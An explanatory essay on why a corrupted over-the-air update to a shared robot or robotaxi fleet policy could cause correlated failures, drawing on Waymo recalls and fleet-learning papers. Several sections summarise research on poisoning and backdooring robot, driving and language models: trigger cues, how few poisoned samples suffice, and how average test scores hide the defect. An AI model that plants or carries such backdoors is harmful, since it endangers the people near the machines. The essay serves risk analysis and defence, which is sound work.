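# Why one corrupted update to a shared fleet policy causes correlated failure

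## How a fleet comes to share one policy, and the argument in five premises

A robot policy is the software that turns a robot's sensor input into actions. A robotaxi's policy turns camera, radar and laser readings into steering and braking. A two-armed kitchen robot's policy turns camera images and joint positions into the arms' next movements. Engineers used to write most of the rules for choosing actions by hand. In a learned policy, the rules are encoded in a model, a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs resemble good examples or lead to success.

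A fleet is a set of vehicles or robots that one operator or developer runs or updates. A trained model is a file, so a developer can copy it onto a thousand machines about as easily as onto one. Many fleets therefore run a shared policy, meaning that every machine runs an identical copy of the same model. The developer sends new versions through a wireless network, which is called an over-the-air update, and each machine switches to the new version without a visit to a workshop.

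A corrupted update is a new version of the policy that carries a harmful behaviour, whether from an attack or an honest mistake. Every machine that installs it then has the same flaw. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than chance would predict for unconnected machines. The worry is that a fault that began with one robot's data or one operator's slip could become the same failure on many machines at once. Human drivers, who each learned to drive separately, seldom fail like that. This worry involves several claims, some much more certain than others, and they are easier to judge once it is clear how the sharing works.

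### The learning loop

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a shared policy on 16 two-armed robots from AgiBot and described the system in enough detail to follow a single attempt through it.

Suppose a robot is brewing tea. Its copy of the policy receives images from three cameras and a short written instruction, and returns 30 joint commands at a time, which cover about one second of movement. If the attempt is going badly, an operator can take over. When the attempt ends, it is labeled a success or a failure. This label is the only reward in the system, with 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

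The robot then uploads the whole episode to a central store, where it joins the episodes from the other fifteen robots. The team kept failures as well as successes because their training method uses both. Episodes became available for training a median of 41 seconds after they ended.

A single learner on central computers draws batches from this pool and from 652.5 hours of older recordings, in roughly equal parts. It trains a critic, a network that estimates from the success labels how promising an action is in a given situation, and it shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. The target of that shift is

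π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where s is the situation, a the action, π_β a fixed reference policy trained on human demonstrations, Q the critic's rating, and λ a constant that sets how strongly the ratings can pull the policy away from the reference. An action with a high rating becomes more likely, and everything the critic knows about ratings goes back to the labels.

Every 50 training steps, the learner sends the latest policy to all 16 robots, and each robot loads it between attempts. The median delay was 38 seconds. The published algorithm has no test between training and release, which is tolerable in an experiment with operators standing by. A robotaxi company would presumably add one, but it would still collect data, pool it, train the policy and copy it back to the fleet in the same order.

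The gain was considerable. The eight tasks ran from restocking shelves and freezers to making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, and one policy did them all. Trained on human demonstrations alone, it had an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Training on the older recordings, which included failed attempts, raised that to 0.88, and four hours of live learning across the fleet, about 60 robot-hours, raised it to 0.95. So only the last step, from 0.88 to 0.95, measures what live pooling added. On the four long tasks that step was larger, from 0.79 to 0.91. (Those scores give credit for each sub-step and half credit for an imperfect one, so 0.91 does not mean that 91% of the teas came out right.)

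Later the same year, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) presented Collective Experience Learning, a method used on up to 96 robots. After an initial phase of human teaching, operators no longer correct the robots' movements. They reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Successful attempts go into a common buffer, and the policy learns by imitating them. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure, searches all the robots' successes for the most similar stretches, typically ten, and trains more often on those. So when one robot drops a charger, the policy trains more on another robot's successful placement.

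The five tasks, each with its own policy, were arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, putting a phone on to charge, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The packing task used 96 robots, and the others used 16 or 32. Average success rose from 81.0% after the human teaching to 97.3%. On the packing task it rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, so failures in 120 trials fell from 25 to 2. The team ran these trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

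Fleet size also mattered. With eight robots the packing policy ended up worse than it began, with 16 it reached 86.7%, and with 96 it reached the 98.3% reported above. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of quantity. The distinction hardly matters to an operator. On these figures, an operator who split the 96 robots into six groups of 16, each learning alone, could expect to lose more than eleven percentage points of reliability. That loss is a strong reason to share, and anyone proposing to share less has to account for it.

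The two held-out robots also show that what some machines learn carries over to others of the same model that took no part in the learning. The developers intended this, but the same mechanism can transfer bad habits as well as good ones.

### Nearly 4,000 robotaxis with the same defect

Public documents contain little information about how robotaxi companies train their driving software, but safety recalls show how widely a company's vehicles share it. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the remedy is a software download. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two such recalls in the spring of 2026.

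On 20 April an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes only this event, but it lists 3,791 vehicles with the same defect. Those were all of Waymo's vehicles that could drive without a person at the wheel.

The other recall concerned freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871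 vehicles, and again an estimated 100% had the defect. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that there were no injuries or collisions.

Both counts match those in NHTSA's letters to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The second recall covers only vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips but is slightly larger, probably because it includes vehicles produced up to 19 May, while the first stops at 20 April.

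The "100%" is the share of vehicles that had the flaw, not the rate of misbehaviour. The construction-zone filing lists thirteen events for 3,871 vehicles with the flaw. A vehicle can have a defect for months without meeting the situation that triggers it, and this difference between having a flaw and acting on it is important to the argument below.

These two recalls also do not prove that a corrupted update is to blame. Waymo gave no cause in the cause field of either form, and the defects may be things the software had never done well. A recall from the previous year comes closer to showing that an update was at fault. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the affected software begins with the driverless release of 20 August 2025 and ends before the release of 5 November 2025, so by Waymo's account one release introduced the defect and a later one removed it. On 22 September,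 a vehicle running the affected software slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

That second half is now in doubt. NHTSA has opened a query into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and most of the school-bus violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy. The construction-zone problem also came back. Waymo had sent its fix to every driverless vehicle between 16 and 29 June, but in November California barred its vehicles from freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes. Over-the-air updates can spread an incomplete fix to the whole fleet, just as they can spread a defect.

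The number of vehicles running the same software keeps growing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covered 444 vehicles in February 2024. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the figure was 4,488 by the end of November 2026.

But sharing is useful in a recall, because an operator can quickly restrict the whole fleet, which no authority can do with human drivers. On 20 April, the day one of its cars drove into a flood, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its whole driverless fleet could operate. It used weather controls and revised maps rather than waiting for a better driving model.

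### Where a corrupted update can come from

A corrupted update can originate in four places, and a check that works at one may be useless at another.

An attacker can alter the training data, which is called data poisoning. This does not require access to the training computers, because the attacker can work through a hijacked robot, a dishonest labeller or a scene staged in front of the cameras. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears. Researchers have run poisoning experiments to find out how much altered data a backdoor requires.

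Honest people also mislabel data. In Collective Experience Learning, an operator's single judgement decides whether the policy will imitate an episode or only use it as a query. If the operator marks a failed attempt as a success, the policy will be trained to copy its actions. Those actions could even get extra weight in training, because the system searches the episodes labelled as successes for stretches that look like recent failures, and a mislabelled failure should look more like them than a real success does. This is an inference from the design and has not been measured. In Wang and colleagues' system, the same mistake would enter through the critic, as a reward of 1 for behaviour that deserved 0.

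Errors can also come from the process that turns recordings and labels into a model, even when the recordings and labels are sound. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives an example. When a robot's control program crashes and restarts, a command computed for the old program's camera image can arrive late and be recorded with a new image. Training "would silently learn from inconsistent pairs". The team foresaw this and tagged every message so that the new program discards stale ones. Over one working day, the 96-robot fleet had 30 fault incidents on 22 robots, so the occasions for such a mix-up are not rare.

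Finally, someone can tamper with the finished model, on the server that holds it or on its way to the machines. An audit of the training data would not detect this, because the data is unaffected. Digital signatures help because they let a machine confirm that the file is the one the developer released. They don't protect against the other three origins, because a model trained on poisoned or mislabelled data still gets a valid signature.

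### The argument

The worry set out at the start comes down to five premises.

1. A local corruption can enter the shared policy. Pooling makes this possible, but it also dilutes. If the 16 robots of Wang and colleagues contributed equally, each supplied about 6% of the fleet's new data and, with older recordings making up half of every batch, about 3% of what the learner trained on. In the 96-robot run the busiest robot completed 222 of 9,834 episodes, a little over 2%. So the premise needs more than an open door. It needs a small amount of bad data to be enough to change what the policy does, at least in some situations. Tampering with the finished model avoids this difficulty altogether, because there one intrusion changes the whole file.

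2. Every copy then carries the corruption. This is close to true by definition, since identical copies have identical flaws. What varies is the exposed share, the fraction of the fleet that runs a given version at a given time. It went from nothing to everything in about a minute among the 16 laboratory robots, apart from any that were still finishing an attempt. Waymo took thirteen days over its construction-zone fix. During Collective Experience Learning, too, robots could run different versions for a while. An operator who releases slowly has time in which this premise is only partly true.

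3. Many copies can meet the activation condition close together in time. The activation condition is the scene, event or moment in which the defect shows itself. If it is rare and scattered, a flaw on every machine yields a trickle of separate incidents that look much like ordinary accidents. If it is a closed freeway, a storm or a date on the calendar, many machines meet it together. The Waymo filings show this on a small scale, with five events in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, and the robotaxi stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco show it on a larger one. Much of the argument's force depends on this premise, and it is a claim about the world outside the machine as much as about the software.

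4. Harm that comes together is worse than the same harm spread out. Here the total stays fixed and only the timing changes: a hundred stalled cars in one evening, say, against a hundred over a year. Ambulances and tow trucks are limited in number, which speaks for the premise. One can answer that an injury is no worse for having company, and that a cluster at least gets noticed. Waymo's safety committee first met about the Phoenix closures on 20 April, nine days after the first event there and one day after the five that came together. But the company responded to a single flooded road within hours, so clustering is clearly not the only thing that draws attention.

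5. Human drivers' errors do not cluster in this way. No update reaches every driver overnight, and one person's bad habit stays mostly with that person. Still, ice, fog and the last hours of a public holiday lead many people into similar mistakes at the same time. The premise is safe only as a comparison: human errors are less correlated than those of identical copies, by some amount that one would have to estimate.

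The first three premises together imply that a local fault can produce correlated failures, and all three are needed. The fourth is the reason the correlation matters. Without it, only the expected total harm would count, and a fleet that crashes less than people do would be better regardless of how its crashes are distributed. The fifth makes the problem specific to shared policies. If it were false, the risk would remain, but it would already exist in human traffic.

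The argument does not claim that a shared policy is more dangerous than human drivers on average. Its five premises are consistent with Waymo's claim that its vehicles cause far fewer injuries than comparable human driving, because an average over millions of miles gives almost no information about whether injuries are spread out over time or happen together.

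## How corruption in local data reaches every machine

Covering a robotaxi's camera or changing the files on its computer affects only that robotaxi. A doctored road sign can mislead more vehicles, but only those that pass it. Altered training data can affect more machines still, because the fleet's learning process may spread its effects to machines that never came near the source. This requires the first two premises to be true, namely that a local corruption can enter the shared policy and that every copy then carries it.

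### From one depot to the whole fleet

Suppose a delivery company runs robots from many depots, and a few recordings from one depot show a harmful movement whenever a certain kind of parcel is in view. A careless operator could have caused this, or a hijacked robot. If a robot was hijacked, the effects of tampering with it would spread to other machines. An attacker could also take control of the pipeline while it collects data, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of security research.

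The pool mixes the bad recordings with thousands of good ones from other depots. Most training batches contain no bad recordings, but the good ones mostly show other parcels, so training on them does little to undo what the model learned from the bad ones. After enough batches, the model may produce the right movement in general but the harmful one when the parcel from the bad recordings is in view.

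Good data can weaken the corruption only during training, because training produces a single file. Every robot that installs the file has the whole defect, including robots at depots whose own recordings were flawless. Having 1% bad recordings therefore does not mean that 1% of the robots will misbehave, or that each robot will be 1% worse.

So premise 2 holds once the whole fleet has the same version, at least as long as nobody retrains the copies locally. Premise 1 has to be tested by experiment, because nobody can tell from a learning system's design how much bad data is enough to corrupt it.

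### What a few bad recordings did to robot policies

Researchers have run such experiments on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return robot movements. Developers usually start with a broadly trained model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of recordings from their own robot. The researchers corrupted this smaller set. The activation condition in each experiment was a simple cue, such as an extra object on the table.

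In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 of the 500 demonstrations (1%) used to train a robot policy, OpenVLA-OFT, with poisoned ones. They tested it on ten tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm identifies objects by their location and moves them. The poisoned policy succeeded in 95.2% of 500 ordinary runs, compared with a published 97.6% for the same model without poisoning. In another 500 runs, the team kept the instructions unchanged but included the attack's cue, a cup, in the scene. The robot picked up the cup and placed it on a plate in 86.4% of these runs, as the attackers intended. Moving a cup is harmless, but it requires a sequence of correct movements, so the attack did much more than cause a malfunction.

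The team also tested a real arm, an AgileX PiPER running π0.5. The training set for each of four tasks had 200 normal demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones. The poisoned policy completed 48 of 80 ordinary runs and an unpoisoned one completed 50, a difference no one would notice in use. With the cue present, the arm completed the attackers' task in 46 of 80 runs and failed its assigned task in 72.

These figures overstate what bad data can do by itself, because the team also controlled the training procedure and had access to the model. Someone who corrupts recordings at a depot would normally have neither. The team also tested two earlier attacks that used ordinary training on a mix of good and bad data, again with 1% poisoning. These attacks hijacked only 3% to 36% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. But they made the robot fail its own task in 70% to 94% of runs, averaged by model,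 compared with 6% to 32% without poisoning. A little bad data can often make a robot fail on cue, but it is much less reliable at making the robot do something specific. The earlier attacks were also sometimes easier to notice. In one case, the success rate on ordinary tasks was 58.2%, compared with a published rate of 94.5% for the unpoisoned model.

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker no control over training. They fine-tuned five models on recordings from a real SO-101, a cheap, 3D-printable arm. The tasks were putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. Each task had 100 recordings, 10% of them poisoned. Success on ordinary runs fell by less than four percentage points for every model and task. With the cue present, between 89.5% and 98.3% of runs failed. The paper calls this "attack success",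 but the attackers aimed only to make the arm fail, for example by missing the bin or dropping the block. The arm did not carry out some other task instead.

Poisoning can work with far less than ten percent bad data. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used the same type of arm and added only 3 poisoned recordings to 320 normal ones. The cue was an unusual word in the instruction. When the word was present, the arm moved to a fixed position and never completed its task. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as it did without poisoning. A single poisoned recording cut success with the word to 6.7%, but poisoning doesn't account for the whole drop, because the word also lowered the unpoisoned model's success to 27.8%.

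All three teams worked in a laboratory or a simulator and poisoned small fine-tuning sets, with at most a few hundred recordings per task. None tested an operator's full pipeline, which may check incoming data, mix it with far more recordings, retrain repeatedly and test each version before release. Their results show that premise 1 can be true, but not how often it would be true for a company like Waymo.

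Those results also concern robot arms, not vehicles. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisoned 2.5% or 5% of the fine-tuning data for a driving model that predicts how the scene ahead will develop. The model's error on ordinary scenes stayed comparable to that of an unpoisoned model. When a delivery rider in a yellow helmet appeared, the defect carried through from the prediction to the planned driving in 86.2% of cases. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to tabletop robots, but the study did not test a robotaxi company's pipeline.

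### Why an average test score can stay high

A developer may decide whether to release a version by running it on many ordinary tasks and looking at the success rate. If f is the share of test runs that contain the cue, s the success rate without it and s′ the success rate with it, then the average score is

(1 − f) · s + f · s′

For the poisoned policy on LIBERO-Spatial, s was 95.2% and s′ was 3.8%. If one test run in a thousand contained the cue, the average score would be 95.1%. In a test of 500 runs, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point, roughly ten times the effect of the defect. There is also a 61% chance that none of the 500 runs would contain the cue.

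In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a simulated racing game. They altered about 2.3% of the recorded driving data, and the resulting policy accelerated on 96% of the images that contained the cue, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned policy. Its mean score in ordinary play was 839, compared with 841 for the unpoisoned policy. The score stayed fairly stable until they had altered 70% to 80% of the images in which the recorded driver was accelerating. A normal mean score is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

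More test runs help only if they include the activation condition. Testers can't deliberately include an attacker's secret cue. They are more likely to catch accidental errors, because these often appear in rare but foreseeable situations, such as a flooded road or a closed ramp.

### Dilution in a large pool

A robotaxi company collects data from thousands of vehicles, which could make a few bad recordings harmless if their share of the data matters more than their number. In a fleet of 3,800 vehicles that contribute equally, each vehicle supplies about 0.03% of the data, so an attacker would need the recordings of 38 vehicles to reach the 1% in the robot-arm experiments. But if a fixed number of bad examples is enough, one vehicle might supply them all, however large the fleet becomes. In a fleet as small as the laboratory ones, the other data would dilute bad recordings only slightly in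 either case.

Evidence from language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, intended to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models.

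Clean data can even strengthen the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 examples from a source with a habit of answering in German. Every example mentioned a user called Michael. After training on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary examples of the same kind of task, without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

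The likely reason is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training can attribute the habit to the task. Ordinary examples of the same task rule this out, and only the name remains as an explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the learned habit is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the poisoned examples to the task (a, small) or to the name (c, large). With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. With only 5 poisoned examples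 and the same clean data, it gives 0.3%, so clean data can bring out the effect of poisoned examples but can't replace them.

A fleet's pool may resemble the matching data in this experiment, since other places contribute recordings of the same tasks without the local peculiarity. The experiment also suggests that honest mistakes are most worrying when they share a common feature. When the team removed the names from all examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings it tried. Randomly scattered labelling errors also lack a common feature and would probably average out, but a mistake that one depot always makes in the same kind of scene could act like a poison. Both points are extrapolations from language models to robots.

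Clean data may still offer some protection. Clarke and colleagues' main model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the habit, and unrelated clean data weakened it. Once the average batch held less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened it again. A robotaxi company's pool could well be in that range. Counts are also hard to compare, because one robot demonstration contains many moments to learn from and so amounts to more than one language model example. Bühler and Schutera consider a public collection of 22,900 robot episodes, where 1% would be about 230, and leave open whether an attacker would need that many. Until someone tests this on large robot datasets, an operator shouldn't count on dilution for protection.

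### Removal by later training

Fleets retrain often, so new clean data might gradually remove a defect. Huang and colleagues tested this by training their poisoned LIBERO-Spatial policy further on only clean demonstrations. Hijacking fell from 86.4% of runs to 77.4% after 1,000 training steps, and to 73.4% after 5,000. By then, success on ordinary tasks had also fallen, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in hijacking probably came from the robot getting worse at tasks in general. Souly and colleagues also found that clean training slowly weakened poisoned behaviour in language models.

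Retraining repairs a backdoored policy much better when the training data includes the cue. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting and repairing backdoored robot policies, retrained policies on matching scenes with and without the cue, using the normal action as the right answer in both. Success with the cue present rose to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and success without it changed by at most 2.2%. But this repair requires knowing the cue.

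Whether ordinary retraining removes a defect probably depends on how often the condition that triggers it occurs. If the trigger is rain, the fleet will keep recording correct behaviour in the rain, and retraining on those recordings will act much like this repair. If it is a rare object, almost no new recordings will contradict the defect. The old recordings may also remain in use. In Wang and colleagues' system, they made up about half of every training batch, and any bad ones would keep reinforcing the defect until someone removed them.

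An operator who does not know the cue could still watch for its effects. *TMT* also presents a detector that learns what the model's internal signals look like in ordinary runs and raises an alarm when they change. In simulations of three different backdoors, it caught 100%, 83% and 74% of the runs in which each was active. For the second backdoor, it also raised false alarms in 8.6% of ordinary runs, which would be far too many for a robotaxi service that stopped a vehicle at every alarm.

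### Carrying a defect and displaying it

Another objection is that data from one place may affect a policy's behavior only in that place. If the bad recordings come from Phoenix and involve a sign that exists only there, the vehicles in San Francisco will drive normally.

This is often true, but it doesn't contradict premise 2. A machine carries a defect if its copy of the policy would misbehave under the activation condition, and displays the defect when it meets that condition and misbehaves. The vehicles in San Francisco carry the Phoenix defect because they have the same policy file installed, but they don't display it because their cameras don't see the activation condition. Similarly, Waymo's whole driverless fleet had the flaw that led one vehicle to drive into floodwater.

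Clarke and colleagues point out that if a model learns from several specialised models and one has a bad habit, the new model may show that habit only in that specialist's field. Tests that leave out the field would miss it. By the same reasoning, a company could test a new version thoroughly in San Francisco and miss a fault that appears only elsewhere.

A defect can also appear outside the place it came from, because a policy responds to what its sensors pick up, and similar things exist elsewhere. In *BadDreamer*, the full effect required the rider in the yellow helmet, but a rider in blue clothes still set it off in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the trigger word always came first in the poisoned training instructions, but it also worked in the middle or at the end. A defect that began with one city's signs might therefore appear, less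 reliably, wherever signs look similar.

The harm a defect causes depends on when the machine displays it. When Kalra and colleagues showed the cue to their racing policy 100 times at random, the mean score fell only from 833 to 795, since an unwanted burst of acceleration hardly matters on a straight road. When they showed it 100 times at moments when probably only one action was right, the mean score fell to −4,732.

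A rough calculation shows how far apart carrying and displaying can be. The expected number of machines that display a defect on a given day is

N · e · p · d

where N is the size of the fleet, e the exposed share, p the chance that a machine meets the activation condition that day, and d the chance that it then misbehaves. Take 3,800 vehicles that all run the corrupted version, a p of one in a thousand and a d of 90%. Then 3,800 vehicles carry the defect and between three and four display it per day. But that is only an average. It would be the same if nothing happened for a whole year except on one evening, when more than 1,200 vehicles failed together.

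## Independent and correlated failure: human drivers and copies of one policy

To distinguish failures spread steadily over time from many failures in one evening, we need to measure how often failures occur together. We can also use this measure to test premise 5, that human drivers' errors cluster less than those of identical copies.

### Four terms for how failures relate

Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of the other. A tyre punctured by a nail on a robotaxi in Phoenix and a burnt-out sensor on another in San Francisco are independent failures, so the chance of both happening on the same day is the product of their separate chances. If each happens on one day in a thousand, both happen on one day in a million.

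Failures are correlated if they coincide more often than this product predicts. For example, if one car slides off the road on the first icy morning of winter, others probably will too. The term applies whatever the cause, and two causes matter here.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several units fail without any of them affecting the others. Ice can cause such failures among human drivers, and a shared policy caused them in Phoenix on 19 April, when Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs five times. In a cascading failure, one failure causes the next, as in a motorway pile-up where one driver brakes hard, a second hits the first and a third hits both. A robotaxi that stops in a narrow street can start a small cascade by blocking the vehicles behind it.

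A shared cause and a chain reaction can occur in the same accident. Fog may keep ten drivers from seeing a queue ahead, and the collisions may then spread backwards through the traffic. The two problems need different remedies. Longer gaps between cars help against a pile-up but do nothing for two robotaxis in different cities that run the same faulty file.

Assuming that failures are independent is useful because multiplying small probabilities gives a much smaller one. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system and gives a simplified example. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors missed zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If the misses are independent, the combined system should miss about one pedestrian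 in 90,000. To support the same estimate by testing the system as a single unit, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

But all three sensors might struggle to detect the same pedestrians, for example in heavy rain. If the weaker sensors missed every pedestrian that a better one missed, the system would fail about once in 500 encounters, based on the same sensor data. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their framework includes a later step to examine dependence.

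### A fleet of 1,000 vehicles with one expected failure a day

Take N machines, each with a probability p of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is Np. How far the actual number tends to stray from this is its variance:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is itself a number of failures. If each machine counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not, p(1 − p) is the variance for one machine. The symbol ρ is the correlation between two machines. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together or not at all. For two machines with the same p,

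ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

so ρ measures how much more often the two fail together than independence predicts.

The square bracket in the variance comes from counting pairs. Each machine contributes p(1 − p) by itself, which gives the part in front of the bracket. Each machine is also paired with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds ρp(1 − p). If some pairs are more strongly correlated than others, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

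If each of 1,000 vehicles breaks down on one day in a thousand, the operator expects one failure a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 1, and the chance of ten or more failures in a day is about 1 in 10 million, or roughly one such day every 25,000 years.

Suppose instead that the vehicles never fail separately, but a shared cause stops all of them with probability 0.001 a day, or about once every three years. The expected number of failures per day is still one, but the standard deviation is about 32, and the chance of ten or more failures in a day is 1 in 1,000.

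A shared cause may stop only some of the vehicles. If it occurs with probability 0.002 a day and each vehicle then stops with probability 0.5, the chance that two given vehicles both stop is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0005. This makes ρ about 0.5 and the standard deviation about 22. Around 500 vehicles now stop on a bad day instead of 1,000, but bad days are twice as frequent.

The last row of the table adds a mixed case, in which half of the expected failures are separate breakdowns and half come from a cause that stops everything.

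| Daily causes of failure (mean of one failure a day in every row) | ρ | Standard deviation | Chance of ten or more failures in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate breakdowns only | 0 | 1 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Shared cause with probability 0.001 stops every vehicle | 1 | 32 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Shared cause with probability 0.002 stops each vehicle with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 22 | 1 in 500 |
| Shared cause with probability 0.0005 stops every vehicle, and each also has a 0.0005 chance of a separate breakdown | 0.5 | 22 | 1 in 2,000 |

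The last two rows have the same ρ and standard deviation, yet bad days are four times as common in one as in the other. So ρ shows that failures cluster, but an operator planning for a bad day also needs to know how often the shared cause occurs and how many vehicles it stops.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large fleet, because the formula multiplies ρ by N − 1. With a ρ of 0.001, two vehicles would look independent in their records, but that ρ would double the variance in a fleet of 1,000 and multiply it by eleven in a fleet of 10,000. Independent failures become more predictable as a fleet grows, because a hundred times as many vehicles raises the mean a hundredfold and the standard deviation only tenfold. If one cause stops every vehicle, both rise a hundredfold, so failures in a larger fleet are no more predictable.

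### How strongly human errors cluster

Human drivers also share causes of failure. They drive in the same weather, on the same holidays and along the same roads, and many drink on the same evenings. The variance formula lets us estimate how much these shared causes matter.

*High Ambient Temperatures and Risk of Motor Vehicle Crashes in Catalonia, Spain* (Basagaña, Escalera-Antezana and colleagues, 2015) covers 118,489 crashes that killed or injured someone in the warm months of 2000 to 2011. If crashes were independent and equally likely every day, the variance of the daily count would be about equal to its mean. In 2011 the mean was 64.2 crashes and the standard deviation was 14.1, so the variance was about 3.1 times the mean. In the other years the ratio was between 2.3 and 3.1, so human crashes are not independent.

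With Catalonia's 7.1 million residents as N, these ratios give a ρ of about 2 to 3 in 10 million. Counting only the people who drove would raise ρ in proportion. The variation that remains after subtracting what chance alone would produce suggests that shared conditions typically pushed the crash rate 14% to 18% above or below its average for the year.

Part of this comes from heavier traffic rather than worse driving. Fridays averaged 72.5 crashes and Sundays 51.8. The heat-wave results come closer to isolating error. Crashes that the authorities linked to distraction, driver error, fatigue or illness rose by 7.7% on heat-wave days, adjusted for the number of other crashes that day. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 14.6%, but an increase fits laboratory findings that heat impairs driving. The study excluded winter, so its figures don't cover ice, which may produce stronger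 clusters.

American death counts vary more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports 6,780 deaths on Saturdays in 2024 and 4,875 on Tuesdays. About twice as many people died between 6 and 9 p.m. as between 3 and 6 a.m. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 152 people died on 4 July, roughly 35% more than on an average day. Alcohol is probably part of the reason, since CBS News reported that an earlier study found a high number of alcohol-related deaths on that date.

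*Motor vehicle fatalities during Memorial Day weekends, 1981–2016* compares each holiday weekend with the same three days of the week one week before and one week after. Comparing it with an average day can exaggerate the holiday's effect, because weekends are dangerous anyway. Deaths averaged 142 a day over the holiday weekends, 132 a week earlier and 128 a week later, so the holiday added about 9%.

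In the study that CBS News covered, daily traffic deaths from 1986 to 2002 ranged from 45 to 252. The average for those years was about 117 a day, based on annual totals from IIHS, so on the worst of more than 6,000 days, a little over twice the usual number of people died. By contrast, a shared cause in the invented fleet could raise the number of failures from one to 1,000.

A major album release resembles an over-the-air update for people, because it comes out at a fixed moment and millions of them reach for the same app. *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities* (Patel, Worsham and colleagues, 2026) compared US traffic deaths on release days with deaths on the surrounding days. For the ten most-streamed releases of 2017 to 2022, release days averaged 139.1 deaths, 18.2 (about 15%) more than the surrounding days, according to Harvard Gazette's *you heard it first and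 then died* (2026).

It is doubtful that streaming caused the rise in deaths. Gaurav Sood repeated the analysis, and Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026) reports his findings. He also found more deaths on release days, but the size of the rise did not match the number of streams. *The Tortured Poets Department* had 313 million streams and two fewer deaths than expected, while *Her Loss* had 97 million streams and 63 more. Even if phone use caused the whole 15% rise, that would be a modest effect for an event that reached so many drivers at once.

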